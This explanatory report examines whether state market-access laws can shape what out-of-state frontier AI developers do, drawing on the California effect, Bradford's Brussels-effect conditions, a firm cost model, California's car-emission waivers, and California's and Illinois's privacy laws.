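# Whether state market-access rules can govern frontier AI developers located elsewhere

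## When a state's conditions on sale change what firms do elsewhere

A market-access rule is a condition that a government sets on selling goods, offering a service or doing business in its territory, wherever the firm is based. Such rules matter a lot in the United States, where each of the fifty states writes its own laws but cannot give orders to a company in another state or country. A state can, however, tell that company what it must do if it wants customers there. Sometimes the company then makes the same change everywhere it sells. California, New York and Illinois now have laws of this general kind for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. Whether those laws can govern a developer in Texas or China depends partly on constitutional law and partly on what the developer finds cheapest.

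### Customers in the state, or premises in the state

A state can also attach a rule to something a firm keeps there, such as its headquarters, its staff or a data center. A firm can escape that kind of rule by moving whatever the rule is attached to, but moving doesn't help it escape a rule attached to customers. If a law covers every company that offers a chatbot to Californians, a company that moves from San Francisco to Austin has the same duties as before unless it stops serving Californians. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (2024) drew this contrast for AI, stating that companies find it harder to avoid a rule for everyone doing business in a state, such as California's consumer privacy act, than a rule for firms incorporated there.

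Statutes differ in how they word the link to the state. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) cites two California statutes, one on automated accounts that communicate with "persons in California" and one on AI systems that are "publicly accessible in California" and have over a million monthly users. Neither depends on where the company is registered.

Some market-access rules govern the product itself, such as limits on a car's exhaust emissions, while others govern how it is made, such as minimum space requirements for pigs. Rules about production reach further because the product may be made in another state, and the US Constitution limits how heavily a state may burden trade with other states. Rules about how developers train AI models are also rules about production.

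### The California effect

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued in his 1995 book *Trading Up* that trade can make regulation stricter. The standard worry had long been a race to the bottom, in which governments loosen their rules to attract business. Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, credits Vogel with the name "California effect" for the spread of a large market's stricter rule beyond its borders because firms find it cheaper to follow the rule everywhere. California is the natural source because its market is so large. Ma and Woods (2022), in *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S*, a radio report built around an interview with Vogel, put the state's population at 39 million and its share of American consumer spending in 2020 at about one-eighth. A manufacturer that does not want two product lines has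 reason to build only the one California accepts.

A change in what firms do elsewhere is different from other governments copying the law, although Vogel's term has come to cover both. The passage that Josephson quotes from him is about Congress and a group of eastern states adopting California's car standards. Copying often follows from what firms have already done, because a firm that has paid to meet a strict rule has a reason to want its rivals at home to pay as well. Vogel told Ma and Woods that German car makers, which had large sales in California, pressed for European emission limits as close as possible to California's. The difference matters because a firm that follows California's rule in Ohio by choice can stop at any time, and Ohio officials can fine it for stopping only if Ohio has copied the law.

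The statistical evidence is mostly about whether other governments copy strict standards, and it is mixed. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer 2010) found that, in a large sample of developing countries, those that exported cars and parts to markets with strict emission standards tended to have stricter car emission standards at home. Earlier studies, which mostly combined trade in all goods with all partners, reached conflicting results. Within the United States, *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet 2002) found that California had at best a minor influence on other states' overall spending on pollution control between 1977 and 1994.

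That result is weaker evidence against the effect than it might seem. Much spending on pollution control goes into factories and power plants, and a condition on what Californians may buy does not normally govern emissions from a factory in Ohio. But the result does count against the idea that California leads in general. The effect seems to need a product, or something like one, that crosses the state line.

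### Bradford's five conditions

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), Anu Bradford applied the idea to the European Union, which she argues sets the rules for much of world commerce through its market alone. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), she criticized earlier writers for offering anecdotes instead of identifying the conditions under which this happens, and she set out five such conditions.

The first factor is market size, measured by how much of a firm's business the market makes up. A European directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars led Korean and Japanese manufacturers, who sold many cars in Europe, to adapt, but it had almost no effect on American manufacturers, who sold virtually none there.

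A government also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the staff and powers to punish firms that break them. For example, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, note that American and European toy safety rules are similar on paper, yet Europe has had ten times as many recalls of Chinese-made toys.

The standards also have to be stricter than those elsewhere in at least some respect. A firm that meets the strictest rule usually already meets the laxer ones, so only the strictest rule changes what it does. Until the 1980s the United States had the stricter consumer and environmental rules, and European firms adjusted to them. Europe's rules later became stricter, and American firms began adjusting to them.

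The target of the rule must also be unable to move away, which Bradford calls inelasticity. Shoppers meet this condition, since hardly any would emigrate over a product safety standard. But a shipowner who finds one country's maritime rules too demanding can register the vessel in Liberia or Panama, as Josephson points out.

A rule in one place can lead firms to comply everywhere when their product or process is non-divisible, meaning that they cannot run different versions for different markets at acceptable cost. Sometimes division is impossible. When General Electric set out to buy Honeywell for $42 billion, the American authorities cleared the deal, but the European Commission's prohibition stopped it worldwide because two companies cannot merge in America and stay separate in Europe. More often, division is possible but expensive. American farmers could grow genetically modified crops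 for buyers at home and other crops for Europe, but they would need separate fields, equipment and storage, and some have found it simpler to grow only what Europe approves. DVDs, by contrast, were divisible because region codes let film distributors treat each market differently at very little cost. In *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Gmeiner (2026) notes that even if a company may be able to build separate AI models for two markets, the product still counts as non-divisible if one version for everybody costs considerably less.

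Cars are Vogel's main example of the California effect, but Bradford lists car makers among the firms that use different technology to meet different regional emission standards.

Bradford presents her conditions as necessary. Siegmann and Anderljung treat most of them as matters of degree, each making a rule more or less likely to spread. That seems the better reading, since a firm adds up its costs rather than checking whether every condition is met.

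### The firm's choice

Siegmann and Anderljung break the firm's problem into two decisions: whether to stay in the market, and, for a firm that stays, whether to sell one version or two. A stripped-down version of their account needs four amounts, all for the same period, say a year. Let R be the profit the firm makes from customers in the state before it spends anything on the new rule. Let u be the cost of complying everywhere, c the cost of complying in the state alone, and s the cost of keeping two versions, which includes running a second production process and making sure the wrong version does not end up in the wrong shop. Then:

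- The firm complies everywhere if u ≤ c + s and u ≤ R.
- It makes a state-specific version, a product altered only for buyers in that state, if c + s < u and c + s ≤ R.
- It leaves the state if u > R and c + s > R.

A hypothetical company sells 6 million electric heaters a year and earns $10 on each. It sells 1 million of them in one state, so it earns $10 million there (R). The state then starts requiring a switch that cuts the power when a heater tips over. Each switch costs $1, so fitting it to every heater would cost $6 million (u), and fitting it only to heaters for the state would cost $1 million (c). A second production line and separate stock would cost another $7 million (s). Making two versions would therefore cost $8 million, compared with $6 million for one, so the company fits the switch to every heater it sells in the country.

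If a supplier develops a machine that fits switches to order, s drops to $2 million and two versions cost $3 million. The firm then sells heaters with switches in the state and heaters without them everywhere else, although the law, the market and the price of the switch have not changed. The firm's choice changes at the point where s equals u − c, here $5 million.

| Price of switch | u | c | s | c + s | What the firm does (R = 10) |
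|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 8 | Complies everywhere |
| $1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Makes a state-specific version |
| $2 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 9 | Makes a state-specific version |
| $2 | 12 | 2 | 9 | 11 | Leaves the state |

*Amounts in millions of dollars a year.*

In the lower half of the table, the state requires a better switch that costs $2. With s back at $7 million, the firm no longer complies everywhere. It splits the product, so five million heaters outside the state have no switch. A more demanding rule can thus protect fewer people. If s then rises to $9 million, the firm stops selling in the state. A low s makes a rule less likely to spread, but it also keeps the product on sale in the state when complying everywhere would cost more than the state is worth to the firm.

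In the model, the size of the state affects both whether a firm leaves and whether a firm that stays sells one version or two. Size sets R, which determines how much a firm will put up with before it leaves. The number of versions depends on the gap between u and c, not on R. This gap is the cost of extending compliance to customers outside the state, and it shrinks as the state's share of sales grows. It also shrinks when other states adopt the same rule, because c then includes compliance in more of the country.

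Much also depends on whether a cost is fixed or rises with each sale. The switch adds a cost to each heater. If the state had instead required a $5 million laboratory test of the design, the firm would have paid $5 million whether it sold the tested design in one state or in fifty. That cost appears in both u and c and drops out of the comparison, so even a small s makes selling one version cheaper. Siegmann and Anderljung make the same point about fixed costs, which a firm has already paid once it has decided to stay in the strict market. So a duty to test, document or plan should change what firms do in other states more easily than a duty that adds a cost to each sale.

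The model leaves out three possibilities. Customers elsewhere may dislike the compliant version, in which case u should include the lost sales, or they may take it as a sign of quality and pay more for it. Another state may require something incompatible, so that no single version can satisfy both states. A firm may also ignore the rule and see whether anybody enforces it. Regulatory capacity therefore matters here too, because if the expected penalty is below both u and c + s, neither figure can be used to predict what the firm will do. With AI, s depends largely on how early in development the two versions must diverge, which Siegmann and Anderljung discuss as "early forking".

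### How developers make AI models, and where

A developer first pretrains a frontier model by running large amounts of text and other data through a network and gradually adjusting the network's numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. Post-training adjusts the weights further, using example answers, ratings and practice tasks, so that the model follows instructions and refuses certain requests. Training includes both stages, and the state laws on frontier AI define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file. The developer often uses the model internally first, to write software or help with research, and this can go on for months or never lead to a product. The developer deploys the model by making it available to outsiders through an app, through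 a connection for other companies' software, or by publishing the weights for download. Only at deployment does the model have customers, so this is the usual occasion for a condition on sale. The developer may then update the model with more post-training, new filters, new standing instructions, or sometimes a new set of weights under the old name.

Most of the leading American developers are headquartered in California, with OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco and Google and Meta nearby. Microsoft and Amazon are in Washington State. Brookings counted xAI among California's companies in 2024, but it has since combined with SpaceX, which is headquartered in Texas. The main Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou, have no comparable base in any American state.

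The developers' largest data centers are in still other states. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site running in November 2026 was the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. xAI's Colossus 2, in the Memphis area, had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Atlanta site and Meta's Prometheus in Ohio have also held Epoch AI's record for computing capacity. That record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so no state can count on keeping it. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China has three of the sixty-odd sites on Epoch AI's list.

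The data centers on that list are not necessarily used for training. Epoch AI says that developers may also use such centers for experiments or for serving customers. The owner and the user can also be different companies, as with Colossus 1, which Epoch AI says SpaceXAI owns and Anthropic uses. Still, the locations give a fair idea of what each state could regulate. Indiana, Tennessee and Texas have the data centers, at least until developers build the next ones elsewhere. California has both headquarters and customers, so when a San Francisco company obeys a California law, it is hard to tell which of the two led it to comply. New York and Illinois have some offices, but their power over most of these companies comes from the customers there.

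## Car emissions: California's standards and the federal waiver

The source of California's influence is easier to identify with cars. Ford and General Motors have their headquarters in Michigan, Toyota in Japan and Volkswagen in Germany, so California's influence over them comes almost entirely from the people who buy cars there. But market size is only part of the explanation. Federal law has barred states from setting emission standards for new cars since 1967, and California can set its own only because Congress made an exception for it. Congress later let other states adopt California's standards, which increased its influence. The exception also gave the federal government a way to end that influence.

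### How the waiver works

Congress enacted the ban in the Air Quality Act of 1967, now part of the Clean Air Act, the main federal statute on air pollution. Section 209(a) forbids states from adopting or enforcing any standard on emissions from new motor vehicles. It also forbids them from requiring an emissions certificate or inspection before a new car's first sale or registration, which rules out the kind of condition on sale that a state would otherwise use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), the ban spares carmakers a patchwork of state programs. States can still regulate how people use cars that are already registered.

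California got its exception because it had started first. Its legislature ordered work on vehicle pollution in 1959, and the state developed the country's first car emission standards during the 1960s. The statute offers a waiver to any state that had adopted standards for new vehicles (other than crankcase standards) before March 30, 1966. It doesn't name California, but no other state qualifies. Some members of Congress also expected the rest of the country to learn from California's results. Federal judge Beryl Howell, in a September 2026 opinion in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, quotes a California senator who told Congress in 1967 that his state would act as a "testing agent" for pollution controls.

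To use the exception, California first has to determine that its standards, taken together, protect public health and welfare at least as well as the federal ones. It then asks the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive the ban. EPA holds a hearing, takes written comments and must grant the waiver unless it finds one of the following:

- California's determination was arbitrary and capricious.
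- California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- The standards or the way California enforces them are inconsistent with section 202(a), the part of the Act under which EPA sets its own standards with regard to feasibility, cost and the time manufacturers need.

These grounds make it hard for EPA to refuse a standard just because it would have chosen a weaker one. California has made more than a hundred requests since 1967, and as of 2025 EPA had refused only one, in 2008.

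Congress allowed other states to adopt California's standards through section 177, which Howell dates to 1977. A state does not need EPA's permission, but it must have an approved plan for meeting national air quality limits, give manufacturers two years' notice, and copy the standards exactly. It also may not do anything that would make carmakers build a "third vehicle" different from the one California has certified. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards, however many states adopt California's.

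By 2025, seventeen states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. California's regulator, the Air Resources Board, estimates that they and California account for 39.7% of new registrations of cars and light trucks. Any single standard covers less of the market, because many states have copied only some. In 2019, for example, fourteen other states had California's greenhouse gas standards for cars, but only twelve also had its quota for zero-emission cars.

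### One car or two

For decades, carmakers often responded to California's standards by building a "California" version of a model, with extra or differently tuned emission controls, and a "49-state" version for the rest of the country. When other states began copying California, carmakers sold the California version there too, but they also kept selling the 49-state version elsewhere. Howell quotes a 1993 ruling in which a federal court in New York accepted that dealers in the states that copied California would be limited to "California certified vehicles". That limit would have meant little if carmakers had already been selling the same cars everywhere.

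Much of the spread of California's car emission standards came from other governments copying them, so the most famous example of the California effect is not mainly one of firms choosing to follow one state's rule everywhere. The first federal emission standards borrowed heavily from California's. California began requiring onboard diagnostics, the electronics that detect faulty emission controls, in new cars in 1988, and Congress required them nationwide two years later. Josephson quotes Vogel as writing that Congress raised national standards to California's level in 1990, and that twelve eastern states asked in 1994 to adopt the stricter standards California had written since.

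As other states copied California's standards, carmakers also had less to gain from building a separate version for the remaining states. Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars a year in the United States and a cleaner exhaust system adds $100 to the cost of each. Fitting it to every car costs $100 million. If only California requires it, and California buys one car in eight, fitting it only there costs $12.5 million, so building two versions saves money as long as keeping them separate costs less than $87.5 million. Once states with 40% of sales require the system, fitting it only in those states costs $40 million, and the threshold falls to $60 million. A company that spends $70 million on keeping the versions separate would then save $10 million by fitting the system to every car.

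But $60 million is still a lot to save, so the growing number of states alone probably can't explain the move to a single car. The gap between the two standards matters at least as much. When federal standards are close to California's, the extra equipment costs little and carmakers have hardly any reason to leave it out of cars sold in Ohio.

The best-documented move to a single fleet happened in this second way, through a deal between governments. California passed the first state law on greenhouse gases from cars in 2002. The Bush administration refused the waiver in 2008 because, it reasoned, these gases spread evenly around the globe and so do not create a special problem for California. The Obama administration granted the waiver in 2009 and negotiated a settlement in which California agreed to treat any car that met the federal greenhouse gas standards as meeting its own, EPA agreed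 to grant a waiver for the state's next set of standards, and the carmakers agreed to drop a lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service says the purpose was to let manufacturers build one fleet that would satisfy California, EPA and the federal fuel economy regulator. California's threat to enforce different standards presumably helped it get federal ones it could accept, but carmakers built to those standards in every state because they were federal law.

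The quota for zero-emission cars, by contrast, requires a certain share of the cars that each manufacturer sells in California to produce no exhaust emissions. A carmaker can meet it by sending more electric cars to California, without changing any model it sells elsewhere. The quota is divisible in a way that a design requirement is not, because it applies to the mix of cars sold rather than to each car.

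Recent sales are consistent with this. In the third quarter of 2026, fully electric cars made up 16.3% of new car sales in California and 6.4% nationally, according to the California Energy Commission's *California ZEV Sales Maintain Strong Performance in Q3* (2026). The gap between California and the other states is wider, since the national figure includes California. The quota may not be the only cause, since the state also pays an incentive to buyers and Californians may just like electric cars more. Still, the figures show that carmakers can sell a very different mix of cars in one state.

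Another weakness of rules about averages is that they can shift some emissions to other states instead of eliminating them. If a federal rule also limits the average emissions of all the cars a company sells nationwide, each cleaner car it sells to satisfy California allows it to sell a dirtier one in another state. Out-of-state buyers may also help pay for California's rule. A fuel industry group that opposed the waiver EPA granted in 2013 estimated that the quota would cost well over $100 million and predicted that new-car buyers everywhere would bear the cost. The group had an interest in a high estimate, but a company can spread the cost of an electric model over the prices of its other cars.

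### The 2019 agreements

In 2018, the first Trump administration proposed withdrawing the 2013 waiver for greenhouse gas standards and the zero-emission quota, and it completed the withdrawal in September 2019. One argument was that the waiver had never been valid, because the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 bars state laws "related to" fuel economy. A car emits less carbon dioxide mainly by burning less fuel, so on this reading a limit on carbon dioxide is also a limit on fuel use. EPA also repeated its 2008 argument that climate change is not a condition special to California. And it reinterpreted section 177 so that other states could not adopt California's greenhouse gas standards even if California had a waiver for them. California and the states that had adopted its standards all lost their authority to enforce them.

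Meanwhile, several carmakers began making agreements with California to follow its terms for the cars they sold nationwide. Howell names Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen. Drawing on a 2024 appeals court ruling, she says they kept reducing emissions because they had already invested in updating their fleets and because consumers increasingly wanted electric cars.

Complying with California's standards everywhere was cheaper because carmakers could not recover the money they had already spent on cleaner engines, and buyers in other states might pay for the cleaner car. Carmakers also plan models years ahead, and they could see that a new president might restore the waiver before their next models went on sale.

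The agreements covered cars sold in states that had not adopted California's standards, which the waiver never did. California could not have required this by law, so it needed carmakers to agree, and most are not on Howell's list. The federal government has since attacked the same method for heavy-duty trucks. The *United States’ Complaint in Intervention* describes an agreement called the Clean Truck Partnership as California's attempt to enforce standards that federal law displaces. If courts accept that argument, a state that loses the power to legislate will not be able to rely on agreements instead.

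### How the federal government took the power back

In March 2022, under President Biden, EPA restored the waiver it had withdrawn in 2019, along with other states' right to copy California's greenhouse gas standards. A federal appeals court ruled for California in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled that fuel producers could sue over the waiver, but it did not decide whether the waiver was valid (Los Angeles Times, *Supreme Court says oil industry may sue over California's drive*, 2025).

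By then, the second Trump administration had found a more lasting method. In January 2025, just before Biden left office, EPA had granted a waiver for Advanced Clean Cars II, the regulation under which California planned to require zero emissions from new cars by 2035. In February, the new head of EPA announced that the agency would send this waiver and two for trucks to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 statute lets Congress cancel a new federal regulation with a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes.

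EPA stated in the waivers that they were not regulations. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on such questions, agreed, and so did the Senate parliamentarian. The Senate's leaders got around the objection with a procedural vote, both chambers passed the resolutions, and Trump signed them on June 12, 2025. At the signing he described them as preventing a "nationwide electric vehicle mandate". Under the Act, EPA cannot reissue a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law. A future president therefore can't restore these waivers the way Biden restored the earlier one.

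This time, much of the car industry sided against California. Shepardson (2026), in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*, reports that Toyota and General Motors were among the carmakers that lobbied for relief from the state's rules. Neither is among the five companies that Howell names from 2019. But in September 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's main trade group, and the national association of car dealers asked to join the federal government's side in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States*.

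The difference is probably how much the companies still had to spend. In 2019, they had already paid for most of the work they were being asked to continue. A zero-emission requirement for 2035 meant replacing most of what they sold and finding a buyer for each additional electric car. According to Shepardson, Congress and EPA have also made electric cars more expensive to buy and gasoline cars easier to sell. This makes California's preferred car a worse product for the rest of the country.

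California and ten other states sued over the resolutions on the day Trump signed them. They argue that EPA relabeled the waivers as rules to get them before Congress, and that the resolutions violate the separation of powers and the states' constitutional rights. EPA answered that "California lost a vote in Congress" (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Defends Move to Deny California's Vehicle Emissions Waivers*, 2025). The trial court heard the federal government's motion to dismiss in February 2026. In July, an appeals court let groups representing carmakers and dealers join the case. As of late October, the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States* listed no decision on whether the resolutions were valid.

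The dispute has spread to older standards. In February 2026, EPA repealed the federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and the 2009 finding they rested on (Aber, Freedhoff and colleagues, *EPA Sends 4 More California Vehicle Emission Waivers to Congress*, 2026). In March, the federal government sued the California Air Resources Board, reviving the argument that fuel economy law displaces the state's carbon dioxide limits and zero-emission quota. The Board issued an emergency rule that month stating that its limits remained in effect. In June, the Justice Department challenged that rule too, complaining that California's regulations change which cars manufacturers produce in the United States (Bloomberg Law, *Trump DOJ Challenges California Emergency Vehicle Emissions Rule*, 2026).

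EPA sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026, including one granted in 2009, and another two in July. California sued over the first four. On September 2, Howell issued a preliminary injunction (a temporary order pending a full decision) requiring EPA to restore the situation that existed before June. She found that EPA could not call the waivers "rules" when reporting to Congress and then deny that it had reclassified them. So California has lost its newest waivers for cars and trucks unless the states win their suit. It keeps the older ones only as long as the injunction holds and the fuel economy suit does not succeed.

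### How far the example applies to AI

California's car standards apply to a finished product. An official can measure a car's exhaust emissions without visiting the factory in Japan or asking how the engineers designed the engine. The standards can also apply as the car ages, and the rules behind the 2013 waiver extended the distance over which a car must stay within its limits from 120,000 to 150,000 miles. Bradford, quoted by Josephson, makes the same distinction for the European Union, saying it can refuse entry to a product much more easily than it can police what people do abroad.

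A state could test a deployed AI model roughly as it tests a car, for instance by checking whether the model gives usable instructions for making a weapon. The test would be less reliable than one on a car, since the answers depend on how the tester phrases the request and the developer may change the model the next week. An official also cannot tell from the answers whether the developer followed its own safety procedures during training or how it used the model internally, so the state needs documents or access to the company to find out. The car standards are therefore a good precedent for conditions on what a deployed model does, but a weaker one for conditions on how a developer made it.

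Other states can also expand the market an AI rule covers by adopting it themselves, and they don't need a provision like section 177 to allow it. But no federal law requires their versions to be identical. If seventeen states each adopted California's AI law with a few changes, developers would have eighteen laws to read, whereas carmakers would still have two standards to meet. Developers could follow the strictest version of each duty only as long as no two laws conflicted. State legislators can avoid conflicts by agreeing on a common text, but any legislature is free to depart from it.

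State AI laws also have a different legal footing from state car standards. No federal statute requires a state to get a waiver before it regulates AI, so no federal agency has a waiver to withdraw. Congress has not approved such state laws either. When it let other states adopt California's car standards, it knowingly accepted some burden on interstate trade, as the New York court pointed out in 1993, so opponents of those standards have fought mostly over what federal statutes mean. A company that objects to a state AI law can argue that the law's burden on interstate trade is unconstitutional, as fuel producers did with California's low-carbon fuel standard.

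The federal government is already trying to displace state AI laws, and Congress could do so while leaving an exception modeled on section 209. California might find it hard to qualify. EPA reasoned in 2008 and 2019 that a global problem is not a compelling and extraordinary condition of one state. That reasoning would apply at least as well to AI, because a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon is no more dangerous to people in Los Angeles than to people in Chicago.

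AI developers may also have less reason than carmakers to keep complying after a rule ends. By 2019, carmakers had spent years and a great deal of money on cleaner fleets. A developer that has written a safety policy and set up an incident-reporting procedure has invested much less and could drop either within days.

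## Personal data: California's privacy act and Illinois's biometric law

A website is much cheaper to vary by state than a car, because a company can estimate a visitor's location from their internet address and show Californians one page and Texans another. This makes it easier to limit the effects of a state's personal data law to that state. Still, companies have responded to two such laws, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 and Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, in almost every way open to them, from complying nationwide to keeping a product out of the state. Both laws can apply to companies with no office in the state. They differ mainly in who can enforce them and how much a violation can cost.

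### Whom California's act covers

Under the act, Californians can ask a business what information it has about them, require it to correct or delete that information, and tell it to stop selling the information or sharing it for targeted advertising. A "business" here is a for-profit company that does business in California, decides why and how to use Californians' personal information, and meets at least one of these thresholds:

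- It had gross revenue of more than $26.625 million in the previous calendar year.
- It buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 Californian residents or households a year.
- It gets at least half its revenue from selling or sharing Californians' personal information.

The revenue threshold was originally $25 million. Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024) explains that the state must adjust it for inflation every two years, so the next change is due in January 2027. Revenue from outside California also counts, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. A company with $30 million in annual revenue, nearly all of it from Ohio, therefore meets the threshold if it does any business in California.

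The act does not define "does business". The California Privacy Protection Agency's checklist for companies, *Does My Business Need To Comply With The CCPA?*, includes the question of whether a company does business in California but does not explain the term. Lawyers often borrow the definition in California's tax code, which is based on taking part in transactions for financial gain. An online shop that regularly sells to Californians almost certainly qualifies, wherever its staff work.

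Only California residents have rights under the act, and they keep those rights while temporarily out of the state, according to the California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*. The act exempts commercial conduct that takes place "wholly outside of California". Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 15. Exemptions* reproduces the exemption's three conditions: the business collected the information while the consumer was outside California, no part of the sale occurred in California, and the business sells no information it collected while the consumer was in California. If a Sacramento resident fills in a form at a ski shop in Denver, the shop can sell what she wrote, provided the sale also takes place outside California. It cannot use the exemption to sell a record of what she viewed on its website from home.

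Online companies mostly deal with people at home, so the exemption rarely helps them. In *Are California's New Data Privacy Controls Even Legal?*, O'Sullivan (2019) objects that the act regulates commerce in other states, citing the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional limit on state burdens on interstate trade. The exemption gives California a partial answer to that objection.

Consumers can sue only over certain data breaches. The attorney general and the state's privacy agency enforce the rest of the act and can seek up to $2,663 for an ordinary violation.

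### Rights for everyone, or only for Californians

Microsoft announced in November 2019, shortly before the act took effect, that it would extend the law's "core rights" to all its American customers (Brody (2019), in *Microsoft Will Extend Protection Promised by California Consumer Privacy Act*). This probably cost it little, since it said it had already extended the main rights in the European Union's privacy law to customers worldwide in 2018, and that more than 10 million Americans had used its online tool for controlling their data. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also gave all its users the European rights and then the Californian ones. Starry, a small internet provider in Boston, promised to comply in all fifty states, and its chief executive told Fortune (2019) that only a handful of customers had asked it to delete their data.

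Most companies were less generous. In early 2020 a Washington Post columnist sent data requests to more than a hundred companies and published two lists, which The Nation (Thailand)'s *Don't sell my data! We finally have a law for that* reprinted. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Apple, Netflix and UPS, accepted requests from all Americans. The other list named 59 companies that accepted them from Californians (Uber was on both). The lists are not a representative sample, but they suggest that a company's general attitude to California doesn't explain much about whose requests it accepted. Ford, Honda and Volkswagen, which had agreed to follow California's terms on car emissions nationwide, accepted data requests only from Californians. Toyota, which later lobbied for relief from the state's car rules, accepted them from all Americans.

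A company's type of business seems to matter more. Nearly all the companies that trade in personal data, including Acxiom, Epsilon and Experian, were on the Californian list. They have less to sell each time someone opts out. FindLaw adds Facebook and Google to the companies offering the rights nationally. Both maintained that they did not sell personal data, so by their account extending the right to stop sales cost them nothing.

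The best state-by-state measurement is in *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time*, by Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024). They visited 1,016 popular websites twice a month from January to July 2023, using connections that made them appear to be in California, Virginia, Colorado, Utah or Illinois, and looked for the link that lets visitors opt out of the sale of their data. Of the 581 sites that showed the link in at least one state, 453 (78%) showed it in all five, including Illinois, which had no comparable law. Only nine showed it in California alone. Another 99 showed it in California and at least one of Virginia, Colorado and Utah, which had also passed privacy laws, but not in Illinois.

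These figures are weaker evidence of a California effect than they appear, because a site can show the opt-out link to people in other states without giving them the same rights as Californians. When Tran and colleagues followed Walmart's link and selected Illinois as their state, the company told them it could not take the request there. Lumen, a telecommunications company, let Californians opt out of the sale and sharing of their data, while Virginians could opt out of sale and targeted advertising. Compliance was also incomplete in California. About 70% of the sites that the act probably covered had the link, and fewer than a third of the others stated that they did not sell personal data.

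Jens Frankenreiter, one of Tran's co-authors, had earlier tracked the privacy policies of almost 700 webpages for two years from November 2017, when the new European law was coming into force. He found that most American online services gave Europeans more protection than they gave Americans. ProMarket, summarizing the study, describes the global policies of Google and Facebook as outliers and concludes that online services can generally treat people differently by location at little cost. The two studies are consistent if companies find it easiest to put the same link on every page but still decide whom to help request by request.

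Even Californians may get little from opting out. In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) visited 7,896 websites from Californian internet addresses in late 2025, first without opting out and then using several methods of doing so. The methods at most slightly reduced the amount of advertising material that loaded, including the invisible images advertisers use to track people. The websites sent 82.7% of the advertisers no message in either of the industry's standard formats for recording a visitor's choice. Some of what spread from California to other states was therefore a formality that was easy to extend.

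A new California requirement may also take effect only partly outside the state. From January 1, 2027, browsers must offer a setting that tells every site the user visits not to sell or share their data (CalPrivacy's *Annual Report 2025*). Experts quoted in The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) expect browser makers to offer the setting nationwide, because restricting it to Californians would be more trouble. But they also see a risk that websites will check each visitor's location and ignore the signal from visitors in states that don't require sites to honor it. Google and Microsoft declined to comment on their plans.

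### Consent and damages in Illinois

Illinois's law covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of irises, retinas, hands and faces. Before a private company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get the person's written consent, which can be electronic. Even with consent, the company may not sell the data. The California act, by contrast, mostly lets a company collect data until somebody objects.

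Illinois's biometric law has no revenue threshold and no clause about doing business in the state. The Illinois Supreme Court has a general rule that a person can sue under a state statute like this one only if the relevant events happened "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. Facebook argued that it had processed Illinois users' photos on servers elsewhere, but a federal appeals court concluded in 2019 that the legislature had probably meant to protect people in Illinois even if some of the processing took place outside the state.

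People can sue a company that violates their rights under Illinois's biometric law for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose, or for their actual losses if those are higher. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that they need not show any harm beyond the violation. In 2023, in a case against the hamburger chain White Castle, it held that every scan without consent counted as a separate violation. White Castle had estimated that this reading could cost it more than $17 billion for fingerprint scans of about 9,500 workers. The legislature changed the law in August 2024 so that a person can recover only once from a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way.

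### Leaving Illinois out

Some companies responded by switching off a feature in certain states. In January 2018 Google's Arts & Culture app became popular for matching users' selfies with faces in paintings, but the feature was unavailable in Illinois and in Texas, which has its own biometric law. Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, did the same in December 2025 with a feature that recognizes familiar visitors. In 2020 Ring was on the list of companies accepting California-style data requests from all Americans, so a company can follow one state's rule nationwide and make a state-specific version of its product for another.

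Sony kept its robot dog Aibo out of Illinois entirely, telling customers that it was not for sale or use there. Aibo, which went on sale in the United States in 2018 for about $2,900, learns to recognize the people around it by their faces. The owner could consent when buying it, but guests and neighbors could not. If Sony sold a thousand dogs in Illinois, it would take in $2.9 million. If each dog then scanned five people who had not consented, damages could reach $5 million even if Sony had only been negligent. Sony could perhaps have turned off face recognition for Illinois, but the dog would have lost much of its appeal, and it was easier to give up a state with less than 4% of the country's population.

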